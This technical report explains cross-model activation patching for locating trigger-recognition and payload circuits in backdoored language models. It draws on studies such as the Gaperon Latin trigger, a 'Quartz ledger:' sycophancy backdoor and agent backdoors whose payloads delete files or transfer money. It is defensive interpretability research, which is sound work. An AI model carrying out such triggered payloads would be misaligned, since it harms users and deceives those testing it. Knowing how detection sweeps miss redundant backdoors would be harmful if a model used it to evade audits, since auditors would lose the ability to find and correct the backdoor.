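# Cross-model activation patching for finding trigger circuits in backdoored language models

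## Backdoors, clean reference models and activation patching

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In a language model, the trigger is usually a word or short phrase. An attacker who can add examples to the training data installs the backdoor by pairing the trigger with the behaviour they want. On all other inputs, the model responds much as a clean model would, so ordinary testing is unlikely to expose the backdoor unless the tester guesses the trigger.

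The Gaperon models, a family of open French and English language models, contain a harmless backdoor. *Gaperon* (2025) describes how the developers inserted a three-word Latin phrase into English training passages, which continued in French after the phrase. The finished model continues an English paragraph about volcanoes in English, but switches to French if the paragraph ends with the Latin phrase. The phrase is the trigger, and the switch to French is the payload. "Payload" refers to both the behaviour and the computation inside the network that produces it.

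Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open models, continuing their training on a narrower set of examples, to answer questions such as the capital of Peru correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the examples, the prefix "Quartz ledger:" came before the question and the target answer agreed with the user's mistake. The ASR is the share of prefixed questions on which the model agrees with the wrong suggestion, and it is near 100 per cent in a working backdoor. Khilar also tracks accuracy on questions without the prefix, about 88 per cent for these models, because an owner would notice an attack that spoiled ordinary answers.

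Before the French appears, some part of the network must distinguish the Latin phrase from other Latin, which is trigger recognition, and some part must then make French words more probable, which is the payload. The payload need not be new, because a bilingual model already contains whatever it uses to write French after French. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of the Gaperon triggers, describes language switching as a case in which the trigger activates machinery the model already has. If so, the poisoned data only had to add a recogniser and a connection to that machinery. A defender would then much prefer to remove the recogniser, since removing the payload could also remove the model's ability to write French.

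Behavioural evidence suggests that a backdoored model's recognition of a trigger can be separated from the malicious act that the trigger sets off. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, trained backdoors into Qwen3-8B, an open model that they used as an agent with tools. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. They also trained the model to emit a fixed phrase whenever a trigger was present, so they could score recognition separately from the malicious act. Further training on examples in which the model acknowledges the trigger but declines to act on it almost eliminated the act, while recognition stayed at 100 per cent in all three models. This is not very surprising, since the training examples included the acknowledgement. More surprisingly, when they installed a second backdoor on top of the first, the old trigger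 set off the new payload in 19 runs, mostly where the two triggers were of the same type and shared a recognition phrase. These results don't show where in the network either recognition or the malicious act is computed, which requires examining the model's internal components.

### The parts of a transformer

These language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues count nine tokens in the three Latin words.

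The network turns each token into a vector, which is a list of 4,096 numbers in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model that Kulumba and colleagues study. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The model has 32 layers in sequence, each containing attention heads and an MLP.

Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, and adds to the stream a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) works on one position at a time: it takes the vector there, transforms it and adds the result back. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the work of a layer at one position as a sum:

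h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the joint output of that layer's attention heads, and m(l) is the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by the sum of the exponentials, which gives the probability of each possible next token. The prediction comes from the last position in the input, the only one with access to the whole input, because attention heads use information only from the current and earlier positions.

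This layout constrains how a backdoor can work. The vector for a single Latin fragment initially contains no information about the other eight, and an MLP reads only the vector at its own position. Attention heads must therefore combine information about the fragments before any part of the network can detect the whole phrase. Later, some component must write to the residual stream at the last position in a way that leads to high logits for French tokens. One can look for either step in attention heads, MLPs and the residual stream at a given layer and position.

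### Activation patching within one model

Each component adds its own term to a sum, so an experimenter can replace one term and leave the others alone. Activation patching means replacing a component's activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) in one run with its activation from another run, and measuring the change in the model's output. The method takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) illustrate in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in".

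The donor run uses the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the experimenter stores the activations. The recipient run uses the Colosseum prompt, and the model answers "Rome". The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but the experimenter replaces one component's activation with its stored value from the donor run and lets the rest of the network compute as usual. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which building the prompt names.

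For the Latin phrase, the donor prompt is an English passage followed by the real trigger, and the recipient prompt is the same passage followed by Latin that has no effect. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) built fake triggers that match the real one in total length and tokens per word, so each position in one run has a counterpart in the other. The experimenter then repeats the patched run for one component at a time. The 8-billion-parameter model has 1,024 heads to try, 32 in each of its 32 layers.

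The word "clean" has two meanings in this literature. Patching papers often call the run on the intact prompt "clean" and the other run "corrupt", so Kulumba and colleagues call the run with the trigger "clean". In backdoor research, a clean model is one without a backdoor. The terms "donor" and "recipient" avoid this ambiguity.

To say how far the output has moved, most careful studies use a logit difference. For the Latin trigger, Kulumba and colleagues take the average logit over a set of tokens typical of French and subtract the average over a set typical of English. Recovery then places the patched run on a scale between the two unpatched ones:

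recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

All three terms are logit differences. A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1, or 100 per cent, means that it restored the donor's output in full. Suppose the runs give these invented figures:

| Run | French logit | English logit | Difference | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor (real trigger) | 9 | 3 | +6 | 100% |
| Recipient (fake trigger) | 2 | 6 | −4 | 0% |
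| Recipient, head A patched | 5.5 | 4.5 | +1 | 50% |
| Recipient, head B patched | 2 | 3 | −1 | 30% |

Head A's score is (1 − (−4)) / (6 − (−4)) = 5/10, or 50 per cent. Head B scores 30 per cent, but its patch only lowered the English logit and did not raise the French one. Any patch that damages the network might have the same effect. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn of this false positive in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and advise checking the individual logits as well.

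They still trust the logit difference more than other measures. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and logits are a nearly linear function of the stream, so a component's contribution changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount whatever the other components contribute. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

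Copying a component's activation from the real-trigger run into the fake-trigger run tests whether that component is sufficient to produce the French output. Copying in the opposite direction tests whether the French output depends on it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. If an output needs both head A and head B, restoring one alone does nothing, while disrupting either stops the output. If each head is enough by itself, restoring either one produces the output, and disrupting only one doesn't stop it. A recogniser for a three-word phrase plausibly resembles the first case, in which case a search that only restores single components would miss much of it.

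High recovery also does not show whether a component helps recognise the Latin trigger or produce the French payload. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into a high logit for "Prize". Patching the neuron alone restores the answer, because its activation in the donor run already reflects the head's output. Similarly, patching a component near the end of a backdoored model can restore the French even if that component did not help recognise the Latin. To tell the two roles apart, an experimenter needs further evidence, such as the layer at which the effect begins or whether the component is also active on ordinary French text.

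### Where the technique came from

Activation patching grew out of causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that separates a cause's direct effect from the effect that passes through an intermediate variable. In a stock example, a drug gives patients headaches, they take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin affects their outcome. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) treated neurons and attention heads as the intermediate variables. After "The nurse said that", their example model gave "she" a probability of 22.4 per cent and "he" 3.1 per cent. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 2.4 and 31.5 per cent. To find which components accounted for the change, they patched activations within one model, keeping "nurse" in the prompt and setting a component to the value it had taken with "man".

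Meng and colleagues followed in 2022 with a variant called causal tracing, which also works within one model. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, a thousand factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle" and added random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector, the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

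Zhang and Nanda later repeated the factual-recall experiment on the MLPs and found peaks two to five times higher with noise than with a swap of one subject for another. They suspect that noise pushes the network into states that real text never produces. They recommend swapping tokens for similar ones instead, which for a backdoor means replacing the trigger with a fake one of the same length.

### Two kinds of clean reference

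In all of these experiments, the donor and recipient are the same model run on different inputs, so patching traces whatever differs between the inputs. Cross-model patching instead copies activations between a backdoored model and a clean reference, with both run on the same triggered text. A clean reference is a model with the same architecture but no backdoor, and it usually takes one of two forms.

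One possible reference is the base model, the checkpoint from which the backdoored model was fine-tuned. It requires no extra training if its developers have published it. But fine-tuning changes a great deal besides the backdoor. Khilar's poisoned models learned to respond to "Quartz ledger:" and also to reply in the set form "The answer is Lima", and a base model does neither. A component that differs between the two models may therefore be involved in either behavior.

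Khilar measured how large this shared background can be, though in weights (the numbers fixed by training) rather than activations. For every token in the vocabulary, Khilar scored how strongly the change from base to fine-tuned weights acts on that token. The token rankings from two unrelated fine-tunes without backdoors correlated at 0.78. Scores against the base alone were nearly useless for finding a trigger, but they became useful once Khilar expressed each one relative to a handful of clean fine-tunes.

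The other form is a clean twin, a model fine-tuned from the same base on the same data without the poisoned examples. Ideally, the rest of its training is identical, so the two models differ in little besides the backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), which poisoned the pretraining data, the researchers reran their whole pipeline on the unpoisoned dataset, once for each model size. The clean models matched the poisoned ones in capability at every stage. Making such a twin requires having the training data and being able to pay for a second run, so the method suits a researcher who planted the backdoor far better than an auditor who has received a suspicious model.

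Neither kind of clean reference model is readily available for the Gaperon trigger. Its developers planted it during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, so there is no finished base model from before the poisoning, and a clean twin would have to be pretrained from scratch. Lasnier and colleagues work without a clean reference, patching activations between real and fake triggers inside the poisoned model. They argue that comparing a clean model with a poisoned one mixes the trigger's circuitry with other changes that the poisoning caused.

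The importance of that objection depends on how closely the two models match and on what the experimenter copies between them. With or without a clean reference model, the aim is to find which components of the backdoored model recognise the trigger and which carry the payload.

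## The first cross-model patches: entity tracking in Llama-7B

In cross-model patching, the donor and recipient are different models, usually given the same input. The technique was first used to study fine-tuning rather than backdoors. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) investigated why a language model fine-tuned on arithmetic also gets better at an unrelated reading task. They named their technique cross-model activation patching (CMAP) and used it to find which step of the computation had improved.

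### The box task

The task is entity tracking, which means remembering which thing has which property. Each prompt places seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters, then asks what one box contains. For example, a prompt might begin "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and end with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple", and guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. The statements name the object before the box, but the question names the box first, so a model can't answer by finding the longest matching string earlier in the text.

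Llama-7B, the base model, answers 66% of these prompts correctly. Vicuna-7B, fine-tuned on conversations shared by users, scores 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on the same synthetic arithmetic problems, score 82% each. Goat-7B was trained with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions to them. Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat-7B without LoRA to check that their findings did not depend on it.

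### A circuit of 72 heads

Before patching between models, they looked for the circuit inside Llama-7B, the set of components that together do the task. They used path patching, a within-model technique that replaces an activation only along the connection between two chosen components. The replacement activations came from a run on a prompt with random boxes, objects and question, and a connection counted as important if the replacement lowered the probability of the right answer. They began with the heads that act directly on the output and worked backwards. This gave 90 heads, and they dropped 18 that contributed less than 1 per cent to the circuit's performance. The remaining 72 are heads at particular token positions, so one head can count more than once. For example, head 23 in layer 11 belongs to three of the four groups.

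To find out what each group does, they patched between different box prompts, still within one model. Suppose the donor prompt asks about its third box and the recipient prompt asks about its first. If copying some heads makes the model name the recipient's third object, those heads carry the object's place in the list, and not its name or the letter on its box. Two of the groups turned out to work mainly this way. In the order in which information flows, the groups are:

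| Group | Role | Heads in Llama-7B | Heads in Goat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure Reader | Collects information about the relevant statement | 5 | 39 |
| Position Detector | Finds the place of the right object in the list | 20 | 40 |
| Position Transmitter | Carries that place to the end of the prompt | 7 | 28 |
| Value Fetcher | Looks up the object there and writes it towards the output | 40 | 68 |

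The Structure Reader label has the least support of the four. None of the patches showed a clear function for those heads, so the label is based on where they attend.

Prakash and colleagues next tested whether the fine-tuned models use the same circuit. They kept the 72 heads, replaced the output of every other head with its average, and left all the MLPs in place. Faithfulness is the accuracy of this reduced model divided by the accuracy of the full one.

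| Model | Full accuracy | 72 heads only | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored almost zero. So the old circuit still works after arithmetic tuning, somewhat better than before, but it doesn't account for the whole gain. When the researchers searched Goat-7B from scratch, they found a circuit of 175 heads. They describe it as roughly a superset of Llama's, but by their count it includes only 54 of Llama's 72 heads.

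### Copying heads from one model into another

The within-model patches explain how each model tracks boxes. They can't say which step makes Goat-7B better than Llama-7B, and CMAP addresses that question directly. The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Run Goat-7B on the prompt and store the outputs of the chosen heads.
2. Run Llama-7B on exactly the same prompt. When the computation reaches each chosen head, at the same layer, head number and token position, replace Llama's output with the stored one from Goat-7B.
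3. Let the rest of Llama-7B run with its own weights and record its answer.

Repeating this over many prompts gives an accuracy. Recovery rescales that accuracy so that Llama's unpatched 0.66 is 0 per cent and Goat's 0.82 is 100 per cent.

Both models read the same prompt, so every difference between the two runs comes from the fine-tuning, and the token positions line up with no need for a second prompt of matching length.

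The researchers patched one group of heads at a time, choosing the heads from Goat-7B's own circuit. They copied all 39 Structure Readers. From each of the other groups, they copied only the heads that carried out the group's main function: 56 of the 68 Value Fetchers, 15 of the 28 Position Transmitters and 18 of the 40 Position Detectors. They then repeated the experiment with FLoat-7B as the donor.

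Copying the Value Fetchers' outputs raised Llama-7B to the full accuracy of the fine-tuned models. Copying the Position Transmitters' outputs helped substantially, though less. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism rather than building a new one, and that much of the improvement came from better positional information.

The 100 per cent recovery for the Value Fetcher heads shows that the improvement passes through them. It doesn't show that fine-tuning changed them, because they come last in the chain, like the neuron that completes "Nobel Peace". The Position Transmitter result is more informative about where the improvement comes from, because it places part of that improvement before the final lookup.

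In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this distinction on another task. They compared base Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts with a formatting demand, such as writing the whole answer in capitals. They either patched activations across models on the same input, as in CMAP, or copied a component's weights into the base model. A component with copied weights still receives the base model's own inputs, so any gain must come from the component itself. The activation patches mostly picked out attention heads in the middle layers, while the weight patches picked out individual MLP neurons in early layers. Performance dropped sharply when they disabled a few of the top heads before the point where the instruction signal forms, but restoring those heads alone recovered little. Sun and colleagues interpret these heads as routing a signal that originates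 elsewhere.

Prakash and colleagues patched only attention heads, so their experiment could not have found a source of the improvement in the MLPs. CMAP located where the improvement takes effect, but the weights responsible for it may sit further upstream. This doesn't undermine their claim about the mechanism, which the faithfulness scores support separately.

### Can a base model use its fine-tune's activations?

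CMAP only works if activations mean roughly the same thing in both models, because later layers respond to particular directions in the residual stream. If fine-tuning had moved "third object" to a new direction, Llama's later heads would have received noise, and accuracy would have fallen. Prakash and colleagues note that the fine-tuned models could have used completely different directions or magnitudes. The patches raised accuracy, which is evidence that they did not.

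The Position Transmitters are the better test here too. A Value Fetcher writes almost directly to the output, so little of Llama-7B has to process the activations patched in from Goat-7B. The transmitted position is useful only if Llama's own Value Fetchers use it to attend to the right object, and apparently they do.

Later work suggests that this compatibility is common but depends on what one copies and in which direction. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, patched the residual stream between base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" were true, and copied states from one model's run on a true statement into the other's run on a false one, so the input changed along with the model. Patches from the base into the post-trained model almost always worked,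 but patches in the opposite direction, which Prakash and colleagues had used, often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts usable and adds new ones that the base model can't use.

They also compared the residual-stream directions for truth and refusal in the two models. The truth directions agreed closely. On one set of statements about cities, a classifier fitted to the base model's states labelled the instruction-tuned model's states with 96 per cent accuracy, against 95 per cent for one fitted to the tuned model itself. But the refusal directions differed. Removing the tuned model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98 per cent to 1 per cent, while removing the base model's direction left them at 95 per cent. This looks like a difference between inherited and newly trained behaviour, which matters for backdoors,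 since knowledge of cities comes mostly from pretraining and refusal mostly from safety training.

The broadest test is in *KV-Cache Patching* (Loos and Eberle, 2026). Each attention layer of a transformer stores a key and a value for every token in the KV cache, which later tokens use. Loos and Eberle fine-tuned three models on twelve tasks with LoRA, then copied the cache between each fine-tuned model and its base, in both directions, on the same prompt. Where they scored fluency, the patched models wrote about as coherently as the unpatched ones, which is good evidence that the two models' activations are compatible.

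Response habits learned in fine-tuning mostly transferred to the base model with the cache, as did tendencies such as agreeing with false claims, but newly trained skills mostly did not. With the prompt cache from a Qwen2.5-7B fine-tune that always answers in German, the base model answered in German 78 to 97 per cent of the time across all the LoRA learning rates Loos and Eberle tried. With the cache from a model trained to extract records into a fixed format, the base model produced no correct extractions. Loos and Eberle suggest that for the habits, fine-tuning acts like a learned steering signal written into the prompt's representations, which activates something the base model can already do.

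Patching in the opposite direction gave less robust results. Patching the base model's cache into the German fine-tune eliminated the German when the fine-tune was trained at the default learning rate, but 86 per cent of answers stayed German when the rate was twenty times higher. So an ordinary training setting can change whether a behaviour depends on the patched activations, even when those activations are sufficient to produce it. The models had at most 8 billion parameters and the tasks were narrow, so these percentages may not apply to larger models or broader tasks.

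The position of a patch matters as well as the type of behaviour. Laubrock (2026) exchanged internal states between a base model and its fine-tuned checkpoint, for two model families, using prompts that asked whether a human or an AI had written a German text. From the middle layers onwards, exchanging the states at the question and answer positions transferred the effect of fine-tuning, but exchanging the states on the text itself did not. Loos and Eberle similarly found large jumps at a few tokens that were identical in all the training examples, such as the markers between the user's message and the reply. An experimenter who patches only the tokens that seem relevant could easily miss the change.

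A cross-model patch can also disturb the recipient merely by mixing two sets of weights. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) contains a useful control for this. The researchers patched short spans of the residual stream between two checkpoints of one model, using pairs of arithmetic problems that differ in whether a digit receives a carry. They then made the same patch with the donor checkpoint running the recipient's own problem:

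carry effect = m(opposite carry) − m(same input)

Here m is how strongly the recipient favours the digit that the opposite carry would give. Any disturbance from patching across checkpoints should affect both terms, so subtracting one from the other leaves the effect of the carry. The experiment covered only 15 pairs of problems, so it is mainly useful for its design.

### Why a backdoor is harder

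Llama-7B already solved two thirds of the entity-tracking prompts, using a circuit that its fine-tunes kept, and it seems to have been capable of more. Prakash and colleagues ran Goat's 175-head circuit inside Llama-7B, using only Llama's weights and averaging out all the other heads. Accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77, which closes about two thirds of the gap to Goat-7B without using Goat's activations. The researchers suspect that some of Llama's heads work against the right answer. The patch therefore improved a mechanism that already worked, and some of the gain may have come from reducing this interference.

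A clean reference for a backdoored model lacks this advantage. It was never trained to treat the trigger as special, so it has no version of the recogniser to compare with the backdoored one. It may also have no downstream components that respond to a signal meaning "the trigger is present". If copying a suspected recogniser from the backdoored model into the clean one has no effect, the component may be the wrong one, or the clean model may be unable to use its output. The payload could be easier to transfer, at least when it is something the clean model can already do, like writing French. Loos and Eberle's German result suggests this, though their fine-tunes had no trigger.

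Prakash and colleagues also patched in only one direction, from the fine-tuned models into the base, which tests sufficiency. They did not copy Llama's activations into Goat-7B to see whether the improvement disappeared. That experiment is more useful for someone hoping to disable a backdoor.

The box task had no trigger condition. Every prompt asked about boxes, and the fine-tuned models were better across the whole task, so a single comparison between donor and recipient was enough. With a backdoored model, an experimenter also needs runs without the trigger to rule out components that fine-tuning changed for every input.

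## How to patch between a clean and a backdoored model

To compare a backdoored model with its clean reference, an experimenter can run both on the same text with and without the trigger, which gives four runs. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) uses this layout to study backdoors hidden in a model's memory module. It labels the runs C00, C01, C10 and C11, where the first digit is 1 for the backdoored model and the second is 1 when the trigger is present, so only C11 should show the payload.

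They compare ASR across the four runs. A continuous measure suits patching better, because a patch can move the model halfway towards the payload without changing a single answer. Let the margin m be the logit of the payload's first token minus the logit of the token the model would normally produce. With B for the backdoored model and C for the clean one, the size of the backdoor is

effect = [m(B, trigger) − m(B, none)] − [m(C, trigger) − m(C, none)]

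The first bracket measures how far the trigger moves the backdoored model, and the second measures how far the same words move a model without the backdoor. The second may not be zero, because a Latin phrase, for example, could make French slightly more likely in any bilingual model. This formula and the toy calculations below are the report's own, and the numbers are invented.

| Model | Margin without trigger | Margin with trigger | Shift |
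|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −3 | −2 | +1 |
| Backdoored | −1 | +6 | +7 |

The effect is 7 − 1 = 6. Comparing the two models on the triggered text alone would give 8, but 2 of those units appear even without the trigger, because the backdoored model's training made the payload slightly more likely on every input.

The same subtraction applies to a patched model. Suppose that copying one component from the backdoored model raises the clean model's margin on the triggered text from −2 to +3. Recovery on that text is (3 − (−2)) / (6 − (−2)), or 63 per cent. Suppose also that the same patch, with both models running on the untriggered text, raises the margin from −3 to 0. The trigger now raises the patched model's margin by 3, against 1 for the unpatched clean model, so the patch has transferred 2 of the 6 units of backdoor effect, or 33 per cent. The other 3 units of the 5-unit rise on the triggered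 text also appear without the trigger, so they reflect the general difference between the models.

As in the within-model experiments, the untriggered text should contain a harmless phrase of the same length in place of the trigger. Fogel and colleagues, who built a small model for their patching experiments, paired each triggered input with one that differs only in the trigger's six tokens.

### Sufficiency and necessity

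On the triggered text, copying a component from the backdoored model into the clean one tests whether it is sufficient for the backdoor behavior, and copying it the other way tests whether it is necessary. Loos and Eberle compare these tests to denoising and noising, the usual names for the two directions of patching within one model. The names are easy to confuse here because denoising normally means copying from the run called "clean", while the sufficiency test copies from the backdoored model.

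The two tests agree in Fogel and colleagues' small model, which has 14.2 million parameters. Copying every output of the memory module from the backdoored model into the clean one produced an ASR of 96.6 per cent, the same as in the backdoored model itself. Copying the module's outputs at the trigger's positions from the clean model into the backdoored one cut the ASR to 0.08 per cent. This agreement is expected because the attack could change only that module. Ordinary fine-tuning can change any layer, so the two tests can disagree. How they disagree depends on whether the changed parts work only together or can replace each other.

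### Joining two models at a layer

In a hypothetical 12-layer example, the clean model has a margin of −2 on the triggered text and the backdoored model has a margin of +6. Without the trigger, both have a margin of −2. The experimenter copies the residual stream after layer L from one model into the other at every token position, and repeats this for each L from 0 to 12.

Layer L+1 and the layers after it compute everything from the residual stream they receive. Once the experimenter has overwritten every position, nothing that the recipient's first L layers computed survives. The patched run is therefore the same as a run of a joined model, with layers 1 to L from the donor and the rest from the recipient:

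output = late layers of recipient (early layers of donor (text))

At L = 0, the joined model is the recipient if both models have the same token embeddings. At L = 12, it is the donor if they have the same unembedding matrix. So a sweep from the backdoored into the clean model must go from −2 to +6, and a sweep in the opposite direction must go from +6 to −2. The endpoints are the two models' own margins for any backdoor, so 100 per cent recovery after the last layer is no evidence about that layer, and only the layers where the margin changes are informative.

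Suppose that training changed trigger recognition at layer 3 and the payload at layer 9, and that the behaviour needs both changes. Patching the backdoored model into the clean one at L = 5 gives a joined model with the new recogniser but no payload, so the margin stays at −2. The joined model includes the payload only once L reaches 9. Patching the clean model into the backdoored one at L = 5 gives a joined model with the payload but without the new recogniser, which is missing from L = 3 onwards, so the margin is again −2.

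The table shows this case and three others. In the redundant case, layers 3 and 9 each contain a complete route to the behaviour. In the additive case, each changed layer independently contributes 4 to the margin.

| What training changed | Backdoored into clean | Clean into backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 3 and 9, both needed (serial) | −2, then +6 from L = 9 | +6, then −2 from L = 3 |
| Layer 3 only | −2, then +6 from L = 3 | +6, then −2 from L = 3 |
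| Layers 3 and 9, either enough (redundant) | −2, then +6 from L = 3 | +6, then −2 from L = 9 |
| Layers 3 and 9, each adds 4 (additive) | −2, then +2 from L = 3, +6 from L = 9 | +6, then +2 from L = 3, −2 from L = 9 |

When the changes are serial, the result of the sufficiency sweep shifts at the last necessary change, and the result of the necessity sweep shifts at the first. When the changes are redundant, this order is reversed. A sweep in one direction is therefore ambiguous. For example, if the payload first appears in the clean model at layer 9, training may have changed only layer 9, or it may also have changed an earlier layer that layer 9 depends on.

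The row for layer 3 alone matters for backdoors like the Gaperon one, which may only add a trigger recogniser to circuits for writing French that a clean model would also have. If so, the results of both sweeps should shift together in the early layers.

Patching in both directions at one layer between the two changes is enough to distinguish serial from redundant changes. At L = 5, the sum of the two patched margins minus the sum of the two unpatched margins is (−2 − 2) − (−2 + 6) = −8 in the serial case and (6 + 6) − (−2 + 6) = +8 in the redundant case. The single and additive cases both give 0, but a full sweep distinguishes them by the number of steps.

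A negative result can also occur because the recipient's late layers can't use the donor's activations. Both joined models then lose the payload, as they would with a serial backdoor. Running the joined models on untriggered text helps separate the two explanations, because a model with incompatible halves should also do badly on ordinary inputs.

*Alignment is Localized* (2025) contains a real sweep of this type, though the models had no backdoor. The researchers ran a base model and a version tuned on human preferences on the same inputs, then replaced one layer's hidden states in one model with those from the other. They measured the change in

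log p(preferred answer) − log p(rejected answer)

and took it as that layer's causal contribution. If the copied states cover every position, though, they also contain the work of all the layers below. The contribution of layer L alone is closer to the difference between the scores at L and L − 1. Those two joined models are identical except that layer L comes from the donor in one and from the recipient in the other.

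### The same pattern across tokens

In their KV-cache swaps, Loos and Eberle made the cut between tokens instead of layers. The prompt cache plays the role of the early layers, and the generating model's weights play the role of the late ones. Across their twelve fine-tuning tasks, they found all four combinations:

| Is the fine-tuned model's cache enough for the base model? | Does the fine-tuned model need its own cache? | Example | Interpretation |
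|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answering in German, refusing harmless requests | The change acts through the cache |
| Yes | No | Step-by-step reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B | Cache and weights are redundant |
| No | Yes | Harmful answers in Qwen models fine-tuned on bad advice, with the last prompt token left out of the patch | Cache and weights are serial |
| No | No | Extracting records into a fixed format | The change acts through the generating weights |

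The reasoning example comes with a complication, since the base Llama model already reasoned step by step at a noticeable rate before fine-tuning.

The training method, like the learning rate, can move a behaviour from one row to another. Loos and Eberle compared LoRA with training every parameter at the same learning rate. With the base model's prompt cache, response habits such as answering in German persisted in 62 to 100 per cent of answers after full fine-tuning, compared with 0 to 47 per cent after LoRA. That learning rate is comparatively high for full fine-tuning, so the difference probably reflects how far training moved the weights, not LoRA itself. An attacker who trains aggressively may therefore produce a redundant backdoor, which a necessity test at any single place would miss.

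### Patching one component at a time

Whole-layer patches narrow the search to a few layers. The experimenter then patches individual heads and MLPs to find which ones matter, but it is easy to attribute an early component's effect to a later one by mistake.

Take a model in which only two components matter. An early attention head writes a signal u into the residual stream, and on the triggered text u is 1 in the backdoored model and 0 in the clean one. A late MLP adds 8u to the margin, which is otherwise −2. There are two possibilities for the clean model's MLP:

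- **Shared MLP.** Both models have the same MLP, and training changed only the head.
- **New MLP.** Training also created the MLP's response to u, so the clean model's MLP adds nothing whatever the value of u.

The unpatched runs are identical in both cases, at −2 for the clean model and +6 for the backdoored one. The four possible patches on the triggered text give these margins:

| Patch | Shared MLP | New MLP |
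|---|---|---|
| Head output, backdoored into clean | +6 | −2 |
| Head output, clean into backdoored | −2 | −2 |
| MLP output, backdoored into clean | +6 | +6 |
| MLP output, clean into backdoored | −2 | −2 |

Copying the early head's output into the clean model is the only patch that distinguishes the two cases. If the MLP is shared, the clean model can already turn u into the payload, so this patch is enough to produce it. If the MLP is new, the patch has no effect.

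The MLP patches give a full positive result in both directions and in both cases. In the shared case, the two MLPs have the same weights, so the backdoor can't be in them. The copied output is 8 because the donor's head had already written u = 1, so it reflects the decision that the trigger is present but doesn't show where the model made that decision. The same doubt applies to the Value Fetcher heads in the entity-tracking study by Prakash and colleagues. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) attribute this problem to patching itself, because it overwrites the upstream information that flowed into an activation.

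The new-MLP column shows the opposite error. The head recognises the trigger, but copying its output into the clean model has no effect, so a search that relied on sufficiency tests would discard the head and keep the MLP. The necessity test on the head avoids this error, because the backdoored model loses the payload when the clean model's head output replaces its own.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

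Swapping weights between the models, which Sun and colleagues call weight patching, can show whether the MLP itself detects the trigger. If we put the backdoored model's MLP weights in the clean model, the MLP receives the clean model's residual stream, in which u is 0, so it adds nothing unless it can detect the trigger by itself.

That last possibility is the "MLP recognises" column below. An MLP works on one position at a time, but it could recognise a one-token trigger, or a phrase if unchanged heads had already brought its parts together. In this case, the head is the same in both models, and the backdoored model's MLP detects the trigger and produces the payload.

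| Change on the triggered text | Shared MLP | New MLP | MLP recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP output, backdoored into clean | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| MLP weights, backdoored into clean | −2 | −2 | +6 |
| MLP weights, clean into backdoored | +6 | −2 | −2 |

Copying the MLP's output gives +6 in every column, but the two weight swaps give a different pair of results in each, so together they distinguish the cases. If putting the backdoored model's MLP weights into the clean model produces the payload, the MLP recognises the trigger itself. If it doesn't, the decision comes from upstream, and putting the clean MLP weights into the backdoored model shows whether training also changed the MLP.

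Sun and colleagues swap small sets of weights. For an MLP neuron, they take the weights that compute its activation and those that write its output. For a head, they take only the query and output matrices, because in many models several heads share the same keys and values. This swap would miss a backdoor that altered the shared keys or values.

They also connected the two methods by tracing backwards from the 20 heads that cross-model activation patching ranked highest to the neurons that supplied those heads. For the best-matching head, the overlap between these neurons and those that weight patching had found directly averaged 54 to 57 per cent over six tasks. This supports their view that the heads route a signal from elsewhere, as in the toy model but with the roles of head and MLP swapped.

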